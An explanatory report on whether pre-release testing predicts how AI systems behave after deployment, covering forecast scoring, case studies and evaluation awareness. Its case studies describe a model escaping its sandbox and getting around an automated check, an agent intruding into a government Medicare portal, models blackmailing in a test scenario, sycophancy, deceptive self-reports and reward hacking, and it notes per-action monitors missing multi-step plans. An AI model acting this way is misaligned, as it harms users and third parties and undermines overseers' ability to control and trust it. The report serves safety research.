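# Do expectations formed before release predict how an AI system behaves afterwards?

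## What is being predicted, and how is a prediction scored?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to reply to what people type. Newer models also search the web, edit files and run code. Before releasing a new model to people outside the company, the developer tests it and predicts how it will behave, such as whether it will admit that a search failed or invent a result, and whether it will help someone plan a crime. The developer uses these predictions to help decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards, and users later find out whether the predictions were right.

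An evaluation is a test run on a model under conditions the tester chooses, which may differ from the conditions users choose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) had already given the same warning, and added that test results do not predict what happens once somebody modifies the model.

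### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A system's conduct is what it tends to do, as distinct from its capability, which is what it can do. A model that can write a convincing fake invoice may do so for everyone who asks, for one person in a thousand, or for nobody. Researchers often call such a tendency a propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) counts biases, personality-like traits and value alignment as propensities, and reports that considering propensities alongside capabilities improves predictions of a model's performance.

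Propensities need a different kind of scale from capabilities because a model can have too much of a propensity as well as too little, whereas more capability does not usually make a model worse at a task. For example, a model fails a user who asks a medical question if it is too cautious to answer or if it answers recklessly. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) therefore uses a scale from −3 to +3 and scores replies against an interval with a lower and an upper limit.

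Capabilities are also easier to demonstrate than propensities. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a single success proves a capability. A model that breaks into a test server, for example, can break into at least that server. Good behaviour in a test proves much less, because the model might act differently in a situation nobody tried. They conclude that testers lack even theoretical approaches for measuring the propensities of autonomous systems. That seems too strong for everyday misconduct, which they did not have in mind, because testers can count how often it happens. If a model lies about its search results in 100 of every 100,000 replies, they can measure that rate.

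A developer's own staff often use a model before outsiders can, which is called internal deployment. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a powerful model with the wrong goals could escape control during training or internal deployment, in which case a prediction about its behavior after release would come too late. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents one forecasting method as useful for both internal deployment and release.

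The AI that is tested can also differ from the one people use. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda, distinguishes an AI model, the program that turns inputs into outputs, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a user interface or content filters. A correct prediction about the model can still fail to match what users see if a filter blocks the bad replies.

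### Who states expectations, and in what form

Developers publish their expectations in a system card, the document that reports a model's tests and risks at release. Outside testers add their own. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's testing body, UK AISI, argues that independent tests can find weaknesses in a model's safeguards that the developer would miss. Forecasters also make predictions, though the ones that the Forecasting Research Institute helped develop for the *International AI Safety Report* concern capability rather than behaviour. Users form expectations too, often from the last model they used. Testers can also ask the model itself how it would act, and its answer is called a self-report.

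Predictions made before release differ greatly in how easily they could be proved wrong. The loosest is a verdict that the model is safe enough to release. A risk rating puts the model in a band. According to the Singapore document, several developers now report that their tests no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse, and it is hard to think of an event that would prove such a statement wrong. A claim that a model behaves better or worse than its predecessor is easier to test. OpenAI stated that in testing before deployment, GPT-5.5 was "more misaligned in most categories" than GPT-5.4, meaning that it departed more often from what OpenAI intended. Anyone with access to later conversations could check whether the same was true after release.

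A rate is the type of prediction most easily shown to be wrong. It is usually given as the number of bad replies per 100,000. The forecaster needs a definition of the misbehaviour, a large sample of replies, and a grader, which is a model or person that labels whether each reply shows the misbehaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. One is "lying about tools", which they define as misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result.

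### Prediction evaluations

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI proposed testing the people who predict how a model will behave. Chan argues that if a company cannot predict how its model will do on a further set of tests, it probably cannot predict how the model will behave in the world either.

The predictor, who may be the developer's own test team, receives the model's results on one set of evaluations. The predictor then says how the model will behave on a separate set, without running that second set. A judge compares the predictions with what the model does.

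Chan applies this to a hypothetical licensing regime. A developer submits a model and its test results to a regulator. The regulator builds new tests of the same category of task with more varied inputs. In a monitored setting where the developer cannot run the new tests, the regulator gives it a detailed description of them and asks it to predict, yes or no, whether the model will succeed on each one. If only about half the predictions are correct, the developer has done no better than chance. The regulator could then demand more testing or closer monitoring, or block the release until the developer predicts better.

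A score above 50 per cent does not always show that a developer understands the model. If the model passes nine tests in ten, a developer who predicts success every time scores 90 per cent without showing any understanding of it. Chan suggests comparing developers with people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. A developer who predicts worse than these people probably understands the model poorly.

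Chan also notes that a developer who underestimates a danger may release something harmful, while one who overestimates it loses time and money. But punishing only underestimates would encourage developers to exaggerate every danger. He tentatively suggests that regulators grade the reasoning along with the prediction, or penalise anyone who consistently overestimates.

Chan is not sure the exercise is worthwhile. A developer that doubts its tests could run more of them instead of making predictions. If the new results also look safe, perhaps it does not matter that some of the details were surprising. Accuracy might also vary too little between developers to be informative. If nobody can predict test results well, a bad score is not evidence about any particular developer. *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, an earlier essay that Chan credits with the idea, raises what looks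 like the deeper worry. People most want to foresee something like a treacherous turn, where a model behaves well until it has the chance to do otherwise, and it is unclear why skill at predicting behaviour on other tasks should carry over to that.

There is a little evidence on whether results from one set of tests predict results from another. In *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025), Apollo Research, an outside tester, checked its own work. In May 2024 it had built tests of whether a model can reason about itself and about what other people know. It meant these as early warnings for scheming, in which a model deceives or undermines its developers or users to pursue a goal. In December 2024 it published tests of scheming itself. It then ran 22 models through both sets, repeating each test 100 times per model, and found that the first set had low to medium power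 to predict the second. The easy versions of the early tests helped somewhat, but the hard ones were neutral or misleading.

This is weak evidence about Chan's scheme because Apollo recorded no predictions for a judge to grade, used a small set of tests, and says that its scheming tests mix capability with propensity. Still, it suggests that initial results alone may provide little basis for a prediction.

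Even a perfect score in Chan's scheme would show only that someone can predict test results from other tests. The remaining step is to compare forecasts with production traffic, the real conversations and tasks a released model handles. Williams and colleagues did this in a large trial covering four OpenAI releases, using deployment simulation, which replays real conversations through the new model.

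### Three ways to score a forecast

In an invented example, the previous model gave a certain kind of bad reply 5 times per 100,000. The developer forecast a rate of 10 per 100,000 for the new model, but the rate observed after release was 25.

The simplest score is whether the developer correctly predicted that a rate of misbehaviour would rise or fall. Directional accuracy is the share of these predictions that were correct across many kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues report it mainly for rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This threshold makes sense because a rate that barely changes can end up above or below the old one by chance.

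Scoring direction ignores size, so the next score is the multiplicative error, which divides the larger of the forecast $f$ and the observed rate $o$ by the smaller.

$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{f}{o}, \frac{o}{f}\right) = \frac{25}{10} = 2.5$$

A perfect forecast scores 1. The measure treats overestimates and underestimates alike, so a forecast of 62.5 would also have been wrong by a factor of 2.5. It uses a ratio because subtraction would make the error look negligible. Users met 2.5 times as many bad replies as the developer had planned for, but the difference is only 15 in 100,000, or 0.015 of a percentage point.

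Whether an error of 2.5 times is good depends on how it compares with the error of a baseline, a simple prediction that a method must beat to be useful. The obvious baseline is "no change", meaning that the new model will misbehave as often as the last. Here the baseline prediction is 5 and the actual rate was 25, so the baseline is off by 5 times, twice the developer's error.

The three scores can come apart. Keep the old rate at 5 and the forecast at 10, and vary only what happens after release:

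| Observed rate per 100,000 | Direction of the forecast | Error of the forecast | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | right | 2.5 | 5 |
| 6 | right | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 4 | wrong | 2.5 | 1.25 |

The forecasts in the top and bottom rows have the same error, but one gave a useful warning and the other raised a false alarm. The middle row shows that a forecast of "no change" is hard to beat when little changes. A developer could predict the direction of every change correctly and still have larger errors than if it had reused last year's numbers.

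If an event is so rare that nobody finds a single case, the ratio contains a zero and can't be used. Williams and colleagues avoid this by adding half a case to the count and one to the number of replies, so $K$ cases in $N$ replies become a rate of $(K+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$. Zero cases in 200,000 replies then become a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

Chance is the other complication. Suppose the forecast and the observed rate in the invented example each come from a sample of 100,000 replies, with 10 cases in the first and 25 in the second. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that wide in that direction would occur less than one time in a hundred. With 20,000 replies in each sample, the same rates would give 2 cases and 5. The multiplicative error would still be 2.5, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide more than one time in five.

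For their formal tests Williams and colleagues therefore switch to a score based on probability, the negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising a forecast $p$ makes the observed count:

$$-\left(K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right)$$

Lower scores are better. With 25 cases in 100,000 replies, the forecast of 10 scores 240.3 and "no change" scores 252.6; a perfect forecast would have scored 232.3. An error of a factor of two adds about ten times as much to the score when the misbehaviour is ten times as common, so an average over many kinds of misbehaviour mostly reflects the common ones.

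### Five reasons a forecast fails

1. The inputs differ. Users type things that no tester thought of, and their habits shift with the seasons, the news and whatever the new model has made possible. Testers also often pick prompts because they are likely to provoke a failure, which is a sensible way to find faults and a poor way to estimate how often they occur.

2. The tools and surroundings differ. A model that searches the web or edits files responds to what comes back. If the test environment returns a tidy result where the real one would have returned an error message, the model never faces the moment at which it might have made something up.

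3. The model recognises the test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and a model that has it may behave better under examination than in use.

4. Somebody changes the product after release. The developer may rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives ahead of the user's words, or adjust a filter. Users may attach new tools. The forecast then describes a product that no longer exists.

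5. The grader errs. With rare misbehaviour a tiny fault is enough: a grader that wrongly flags one clean reply in 10,000 adds 10 false cases per 100,000, as many as the developer in the invented case forecast in total. A steady fault can also hide. If the same grader misses half of all bad replies both before and after release, the two rates shrink together, and a forecast can earn a perfect 1 while the true rate is double what anyone has reported.

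## When have AI systems behaved differently from what was expected?

Five well-documented cases illustrate some of these reasons. Three happened after release: Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, and xAI's Grok in July 2025. The other two happened inside OpenAI in 2026, one while staff were trying out a new model and one during training and evaluation. None of the developers had published a predicted rate of misbehaviour that anyone could compare with the outcome, so the expectation in each case is what the developer seems to have believed when it went ahead. Most of the evidence for that belief comes from what the company wrote after things had gone wrong.

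### After release: Bing, GPT-4o and Grok

Microsoft opened a preview of a new Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The preview counts as a release because people outside the company could join a waitlist to use it.

Microsoft did a good deal of testing before the preview of its new Bing opened. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), its staff and OpenAI's began trying to provoke harmful replies from GPT-4 without safeguards in the late summer of 2022, a practice called red teaming. A team of experts later ran numerous rounds of red teaming on Bing itself, and other testers looked for faults without hostile intent. Microsoft also built an automated test in which a chatbot played the user, using experts' templates for conversations that might turn harmful. GPT-4 then labelled the results under guidelines that staff refined until its labels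 largely agreed with people's. Microsoft does not say how much of the automated test was running before the preview opened.

Bing went "haywire" several times in its first week, as TechRadar put it in *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*. Microsoft described the problem more mildly in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first seven days. In chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. Microsoft suggested that this happened because very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone. A few people had chatted for two hours, and Microsoft admitted that it had not "fully" envisioned people using the chatbot for social entertainment. Users also found more basic faults.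 Fortune (2023) reported that Bing failed basic questions about the current year, described future events in the past tense and got financial calculations wrong.

The main reason in this case is that users' inputs differed from the testers'. Microsoft says it learned about the trouble with very long chats "during the preview period", which suggests that its testers had held too few of them. The harms it lists as measured are attempts to get round the safeguards, harmful content, and claims that the search results don't support, and a strange tone late in a long chat doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories.

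User ratings did little to reveal the problem with long chats, since 71 per cent of users gave the AI-written answers a thumbs-up in the same week. Microsoft thought that most people would never encounter the problem, and it may well have been right, but it didn't publish how often the problem occurred. It responded by limiting the length of chats, and Tech Wire Asia reported a cap of five questions in *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?* The cap prevented the long chats that had caused trouble but didn't change the model.

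OpenAI had better evidence before its own surprise two years later. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company expected a "fairly subtle" change, and its scripted tests, especially those of behaviour, generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their ratings and habits with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the update. The only bad sign came from some of the people whose job is to chat with each new model before launch, who said that the model "felt" slightly off.

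OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user. It had discussed the risk for a while, but nobody had told the expert testers to look for it, and some of them were more worried about tone and style. The company based its decision on good numbers despite a vague unease.

The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

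OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its second, published on 2 May, described the training. Developers train such a model partly by scoring its replies and adjusting it to produce more of the kind that score well. The update had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked like an improvement on its own, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

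Of the five reasons, the faulty grader comes closest to explaining this case. Real users typed the inputs in the A/B test, but they also graded the responses, and people often like being agreed with. The test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the new training rewarded. A model trained to collect thumbs-up will probably do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not it has improved. Also, nobody had made a forecast about flattery, because nobody had measured it.

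Changes in how people used ChatGPT also played some part. OpenAI says people had come to use it for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Flattery matters more when someone is deciding whether to stop taking their medication than when they want help with a spreadsheet.

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, publicly posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. xAI had changed the code and instructions around the bot late the previous day. In a statement on X on 12 July, xAI apologised and said that the change had been live for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model. It traced the replies to a few lines of instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and another to reflect the tone of the post the bot was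 answering.

xAI presumably expected blunter and livelier replies. This is the clearest example of a product that somebody changed after release, and a test of the model under its old instructions, however careful, could not have foreseen it. A test of the new instructions might have. Microsoft had already named copying the user's tone as one cause of Bing's trouble in 2023, so there was a known reason to try the instruction on hostile posts first.

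### In internal use and testing: a long-running model and an Australian portal

In the spring of 2026, some OpenAI staff were using an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI announced in May that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In July, the company disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused access to the model because of behaviour its pre-deployment tests had missed.

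Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they ran, so the new model was expected to do the same. Instead, it often kept trying. In one evaluation, it had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible and, on the user's instructions, post the results only in the company's internal chat. The task came from a public benchmark whose participants are instructed to publish on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending about an hour finding a way out of the sandbox and then publishing its result.

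OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries cite it. The conflicting instructions help explain the decision to publish, but they hardly excuse breaking out of a sandbox to do it.

In another case, the model looked for solutions that other systems had submitted privately. An automated check blocked its first attempt, and the model found a way around the check. It openly described what it was doing, both in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning. But OpenAI's controls approved or blocked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of steps that each looked acceptable but led to something nobody would have approved.

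This seems to have happened mainly because conditions differed from those in the tests, and the important difference was how long the model ran. If a model escapes only after an hour of failed attempts, a ten-minute test will not show the escape. OpenAI similarly says that evaluation tasks should last as long as tasks in real use.

OpenAI says its staff noticed the behaviour while monitoring a limited deployment, but does not say how quickly. The company publicly disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*.

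During the pause, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to keep track of its instructions over long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can halt it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of those, the model tried unsuccessfully, and for no good reason, to access other employees' computing resources.

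OpenAI also reports that doing better on tests that replay real incidents led to safer behaviour in actual use. If that holds up, such tests do predict behaviour, but the company gives no figures. The tests covered only situations where the model was already known to fail, and OpenAI warns that a replay will not always reproduce the original behaviour. It had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the "several weeks" since it restored access. This is encouraging, but it is a short time for a model whose faults had already surprised the company.

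The Medicare case also involved an unreleased model, and this time it affected a foreign government. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the Australian government presented to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then got into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

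OpenAI later told the agency responsible that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and had left a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said the events happened "during internal training and evaluation".

OpenAI has published no forecast of how this agent would behave, so it is hard to say what the company expected. A spokesperson said that the models "took actions we did not intend", as Asianet Newsable reported in *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. Of the five reasons, the surroundings again come closest to explaining the behaviour, since the agent was dealing with live websites that had real weaknesses. The case is poor evidence of what customers would have experienced because, according to Information Age, the agent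 lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. But it does show that a test can cause the harm it is meant to detect, and that this harm can extend beyond the company.

OpenAI was also slow to discover the intrusion. It found out on 11 August, 54 days after the intrusion, and notified the Australian agency on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, going by the dates in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). The notice went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency saw it for about a day and a half.

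Bing, GPT-4o and Grok all failed in front of large numbers of people, and their developers knew within about a week. In the Medicare case, apparently nobody was watching. OpenAI found the intrusion only by reviewing what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), it was reviewing them because its agents were found to have hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Without the Hugging Face incident, the Medicare intrusion might still be undetected.

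### Why the cases give no hit rate

Five cases in which developers were surprised do not show how often developers' forecasts are correct. Calculating that hit rate requires the number of forecasts checked and the number that were correct. The same five cases could have occurred whether developers were wrong half the time or one time in a thousand.

Reported cases can be misleading, partly because surprises are reported much more often than fulfilled expectations. Newspapers rarely run stories about chatbot updates that turned out as their developers predicted. Two hypothetical industries show how large this effect can be. In both, half of all wrong expectations become public, but only one in a hundred correct ones do.

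| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations formed | 1,000 | 200 |
| Expectations that prove wrong | 100 (10%) | 100 (50%) |
| Wrong ones that become public | 50 | 50 |
| Correct ones that become public | 9 | 1 |
| Share of public cases that are failures | 85% | 98% |

Someone who follows the news sees 50 failures in each industry and almost nothing else. Industry A is five times as reliable, but they can't tell this without knowing how many expectations each industry had formed, and neither industry has disclosed that number.

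The same problem affects lessons drawn from a single case. The GPT-4o update alone is weak evidence that developers should trust their expert testers over their metrics. The testers were right to be uneasy about that update, and OpenAI promised to give such impressions more weight. But OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it describes the testers' reactions only to the one that failed. If they also felt uneasy about updates that went well, their unease predicts failure much less reliably than it seems to in hindsight.

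The cases that become public are also not a representative sample of failures. News outlets quickly report a chatbot that praises Hitler, but a less dramatic fault, such as the "calculator hacking" that OpenAI found in GPT-5.1, can go unnoticed by the people it affects. Some kinds of failure are hard to recognise even when the result is public. None of the five cases clearly involves a model that recognised a test and behaved better because of it. Evaluation awareness may not have mattered much so far, or it may have mattered without being recognised, because observers would see only that a model passed its tests and then misbehaved, not why.

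The public learns about internal incidents largely from what companies choose to reveal. According to Transformer, OpenAI had no legal duty to act on the long-running model's behaviour. Transformer also quotes an observer who thought that even the Hugging Face break-in would probably not be a reportable incident under California, New York or Illinois law. California does require the largest developers to report regularly on the risks of using their models internally, but they file those reports privately.

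The number of known incidents also depends on how hard a company looks for them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October 2026 that the firm was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches, The Straits Times reported. Any it finds will add to the list of incidents, but that won't mean its models have started behaving worse. A developer that never looks will have a cleaner record than one that does, and readers could mistake it for the safer company.

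Reporting rules could fix some of this, but not the other large gap in the record, which is that a model with bad test results may never be released. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and dropped the plan in late September. In The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, says the model had improved in some ways, such as "laziness", but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised and on how it told them about its work.

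*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA, cites the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had or had not done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

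Nobody can check this comparison against the public's conversations with the model, because OpenAI will not release it. OpenAI either spared its users a worse model or, if the tests exaggerated the problem, gave up a good product. It will not find out which, so even a correct forecast will never count as a success. Similarly, a bank never learns which of the people it turned down for loans would have paid the money back.

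Suppose a developer tests ten models, releases the eight it expects to behave acceptably and shelves the other two. One of the eight then behaves badly. Judged by the released models alone, the developer's predictions were right seven times out of eight, or 88 per cent. Across all ten, the figure could be as high as 90 per cent, if both shelved models would have behaved badly, or as low as 70 per cent, if neither would have. The public record also contains no false alarms, however many the developer raised, because the developer released none of the models it expected to behave badly. Chan tentatively suggested penalising developers for overestimating dangers, but these overestimates are missing from the public record.

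The gap may widen as developers become more careful. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch. It had previously used its deception tests mostly to track progress. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra appears to follow the new policy. The policy is probably right, but when a developer blocks a launch because of an unfavourable forecast, nobody can check whether that forecast would have held after release.

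OpenAI reportedly plans to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. Those versions would not show whether the tests predicted the shelved version's behaviour correctly, because further training is meant to change that behaviour. OpenAI could check the predictions better by letting staff use the shelved version under close monitoring, as it did with the long-running model, and comparing what it does with what the tests predicted. Even this would only partly test a forecast about ChatGPT's users, because people who work at an AI company make different requests than the general public does.

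## Do scripted tests show how a model behaves in real use?

A developer that releases a model after testing it can compare the test results with real use, but few developers have published such a comparison. OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra after testing it, so it could not make one for that model. The evidence so far suggests that tests are good at showing that a model is capable of some misconduct, and fairly good at telling a worse model from a better one. They are bad at predicting how often users will encounter the misconduct. A score can understate or overstate the misconduct in real use, and it is hard to know in advance which.

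### Fixed prompts, invented scenarios and automated audits

The simplest scripted test sends a model a fixed list of prompts. A grader marks the replies, and the score is the share that pass. Because the list does not change, a developer can run it on every new version and notice when an old fault comes back. *How we measure alignment*, a December 2026 post from OpenAI, describes using such lists to track faults the company already knows about. The lists OpenAI ran on GPT-6.2 check, among other things, whether agents get round an explicit refusal, hide obstacles from the user, exceed their permissions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents.

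A list of single prompts misses any failure that takes several messages to develop. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued this in a paper of 13 November 2026, which Business Standard summarises. In one example, a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks harmless, and only the whole conversation reveals a romance scam. Anthropic also objects to scoring a model by how often it refuses. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well but fail people who need a kind reply and directions to human help. Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user and respond to the first, and counting needless refusals as failures along with harmful answers.

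Other tests put the model in an invented situation and record what it does. The best known is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model could learn from the emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic had written the scenario to leave the model few other ways of avoiding shutdown, and said it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

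An automated audit uses another model to invent the details of the test. Anthropic released Petri, a tool for this, in 2025. The tester writes a short description of what to test. An auditor model then plays the user, makes up the results of any tools the target model calls, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try a different approach. A third model reads the transcripts and scores them. Anthropic's Bloom, released later that year, takes a description of one behaviour and generates many scenarios that might bring it out.

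OpenAI gives its auditor agents a lot of computing power and lets them change the task and adapt their next attempt to the model's response. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to leave a sandbox to recover lost data, and making up replacement records without telling the user.

### Why a test score is not a rate

How often a released model misbehaves depends on how often each kind of situation comes up and on how often the model misbehaves in it. If situation $s$ makes up a share $p(s)$ of traffic, and the model misbehaves in a share $m(s)$ of those cases, then

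$$\text{rate in use} = \sum_s p(s)\,m(s)$$

A scripted test estimates $m(s)$ for the situations the tester chose but provides no information about $p(s)$. Even if the 96 per cent rate from the blackmail scenario is accurate, the test can't show how many attempts to expect in real use. There would be 96 per 100,000 conversations if one conversation in 1,000 put the model in that position, but only about 0.01 if one in ten million did.

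An audit's result also depends on how hard the auditor looks. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports, in its account of OpenAI's post, that the findings vary with the auditors' access and resources and do not show how often a problem occurs in real work. The result also depends on how attempts are scored. Suppose an auditor tries three approaches from the same starting point and the model misbehaves only in the first. The failure rate is 100 per cent if any failure counts, 33 per cent if the attempts are averaged, and zero if only the last attempt counts.

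In its November paper, Anthropic favours a strict rule under which a model fails a simulated conversation if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. The rule is sensible for finding faults, but its failure rate is not a rate per reply. A model that responds inappropriately in 1 per cent of its replies, independently each time, would fail nearly 10 per cent of ten-reply conversations. Reading that as the rate per reply would overstate the problem nearly tenfold.

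Comparisons between models are more reliable because every model faces the same situations. They can still mislead when those situations are unlike the ones users create. Williams and colleagues report that when OpenAI tested models on prompts it had selected because earlier models failed on them, the scores correctly predicted the direction of only 7 of 13 large changes after release.

### Audits of models with planted faults

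Researchers can learn how much an audit misses by running it on a model they have deliberately given a fault, known as a model organism. Anthropic tested Bloom this way when releasing it, using instructions to give Claude ten different quirks and comparing each altered version with the ordinary model. Bloom's scores separated the altered version from the ordinary model for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, and when staff read those transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often.

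In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data, and it failed. Most outside testers have the same limited access.

Redwood Research, a safety research group, mentions a more recent exercise of this kind that also failed to identify the altered model. It argues that if models often know they are being audited and can then strategically hide their faults, a clean result is weak evidence that a model is free of even seriously wrong goals. Testers could in principle measure how well a model evades detection and use that to decide how far to trust the audit.

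These exercises measure whether an audit finds a fault, not how common the fault is. Some planted faults are also probably easier to find than natural ones. For example, a model instructed to promote itself has no reason to hide that instruction.

### How often models can recognise a test

Joe Needham and colleagues introduced the term evaluation awareness in 2025, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that leading models could then tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use better than chance, but that the best still did worse than a simple human baseline.

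Williams and colleagues later made a much larger comparison with GPT-5.2. They took about 300,000 real conversations, a similar number of simulated ones in which GPT-5.2 wrote a new reply to a real conversation, and six groups of tests. Two of the groups were alignment tests, which look for misconduct: one for scheming, and one for reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. The other four measured capability. The researchers used three measures:

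- **Evaluation detection** is whether a model can tell when asked. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished transcript and classed it as real traffic or a test.
- **Voiced awareness** is whether the model says so unprompted. A monitoring model read GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and marked any explicit reasoning that this was a test of its alignment.
- **Metagaming** is reasoning about how somebody will grade or oversee the work, whether or not the model mentions a test. A second monitor looked for this in the chain of thought.

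| Share of transcripts | Real use | Simulated use | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector classes it as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.9–100% |
| Voiced awareness of an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the user was usually trying out the model informally or wanted help with schoolwork.

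A forecast could be badly wrong if the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. Suppose a model gives 100 bad replies per 100,000 when it takes a conversation to be real and none when it takes it to be a test, and that it tells the two apart as well as the detector did. In real use it would give about 95 bad replies per 100,000, because it would mistake about 5 per cent of conversations for tests. In a scripted test it would give about one at most, so a developer who used that figure as a forecast would underestimate the real rate by a factor of more than 80. In simulated use it would again give about 95. A forecast can therefore still be accurate when the model sometimes thinks it is being tested, as long as it thinks so about as often in the test as in real use.

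That example is a worst case, because the detector was given a whole transcript and asked directly whether it was a test, whereas a model in the middle of a task may never consider the question. In the scheming tests, the detector identified nearly every transcript as a test, but GPT-5.2 said that it suspected a test in only 27 per cent of them. The share in which GPT-5.2 noticed may lie anywhere between those figures.

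The measures differed in another way in the reward-hacking tests, where GPT-5.2 metagamed in 76 per cent of samples but voiced awareness of an alignment test in 1.2 per cent. This makes sense because a model given a coding task that is impossible to complete honestly can think hard about what the grader will check without concluding that anyone is testing its honesty.

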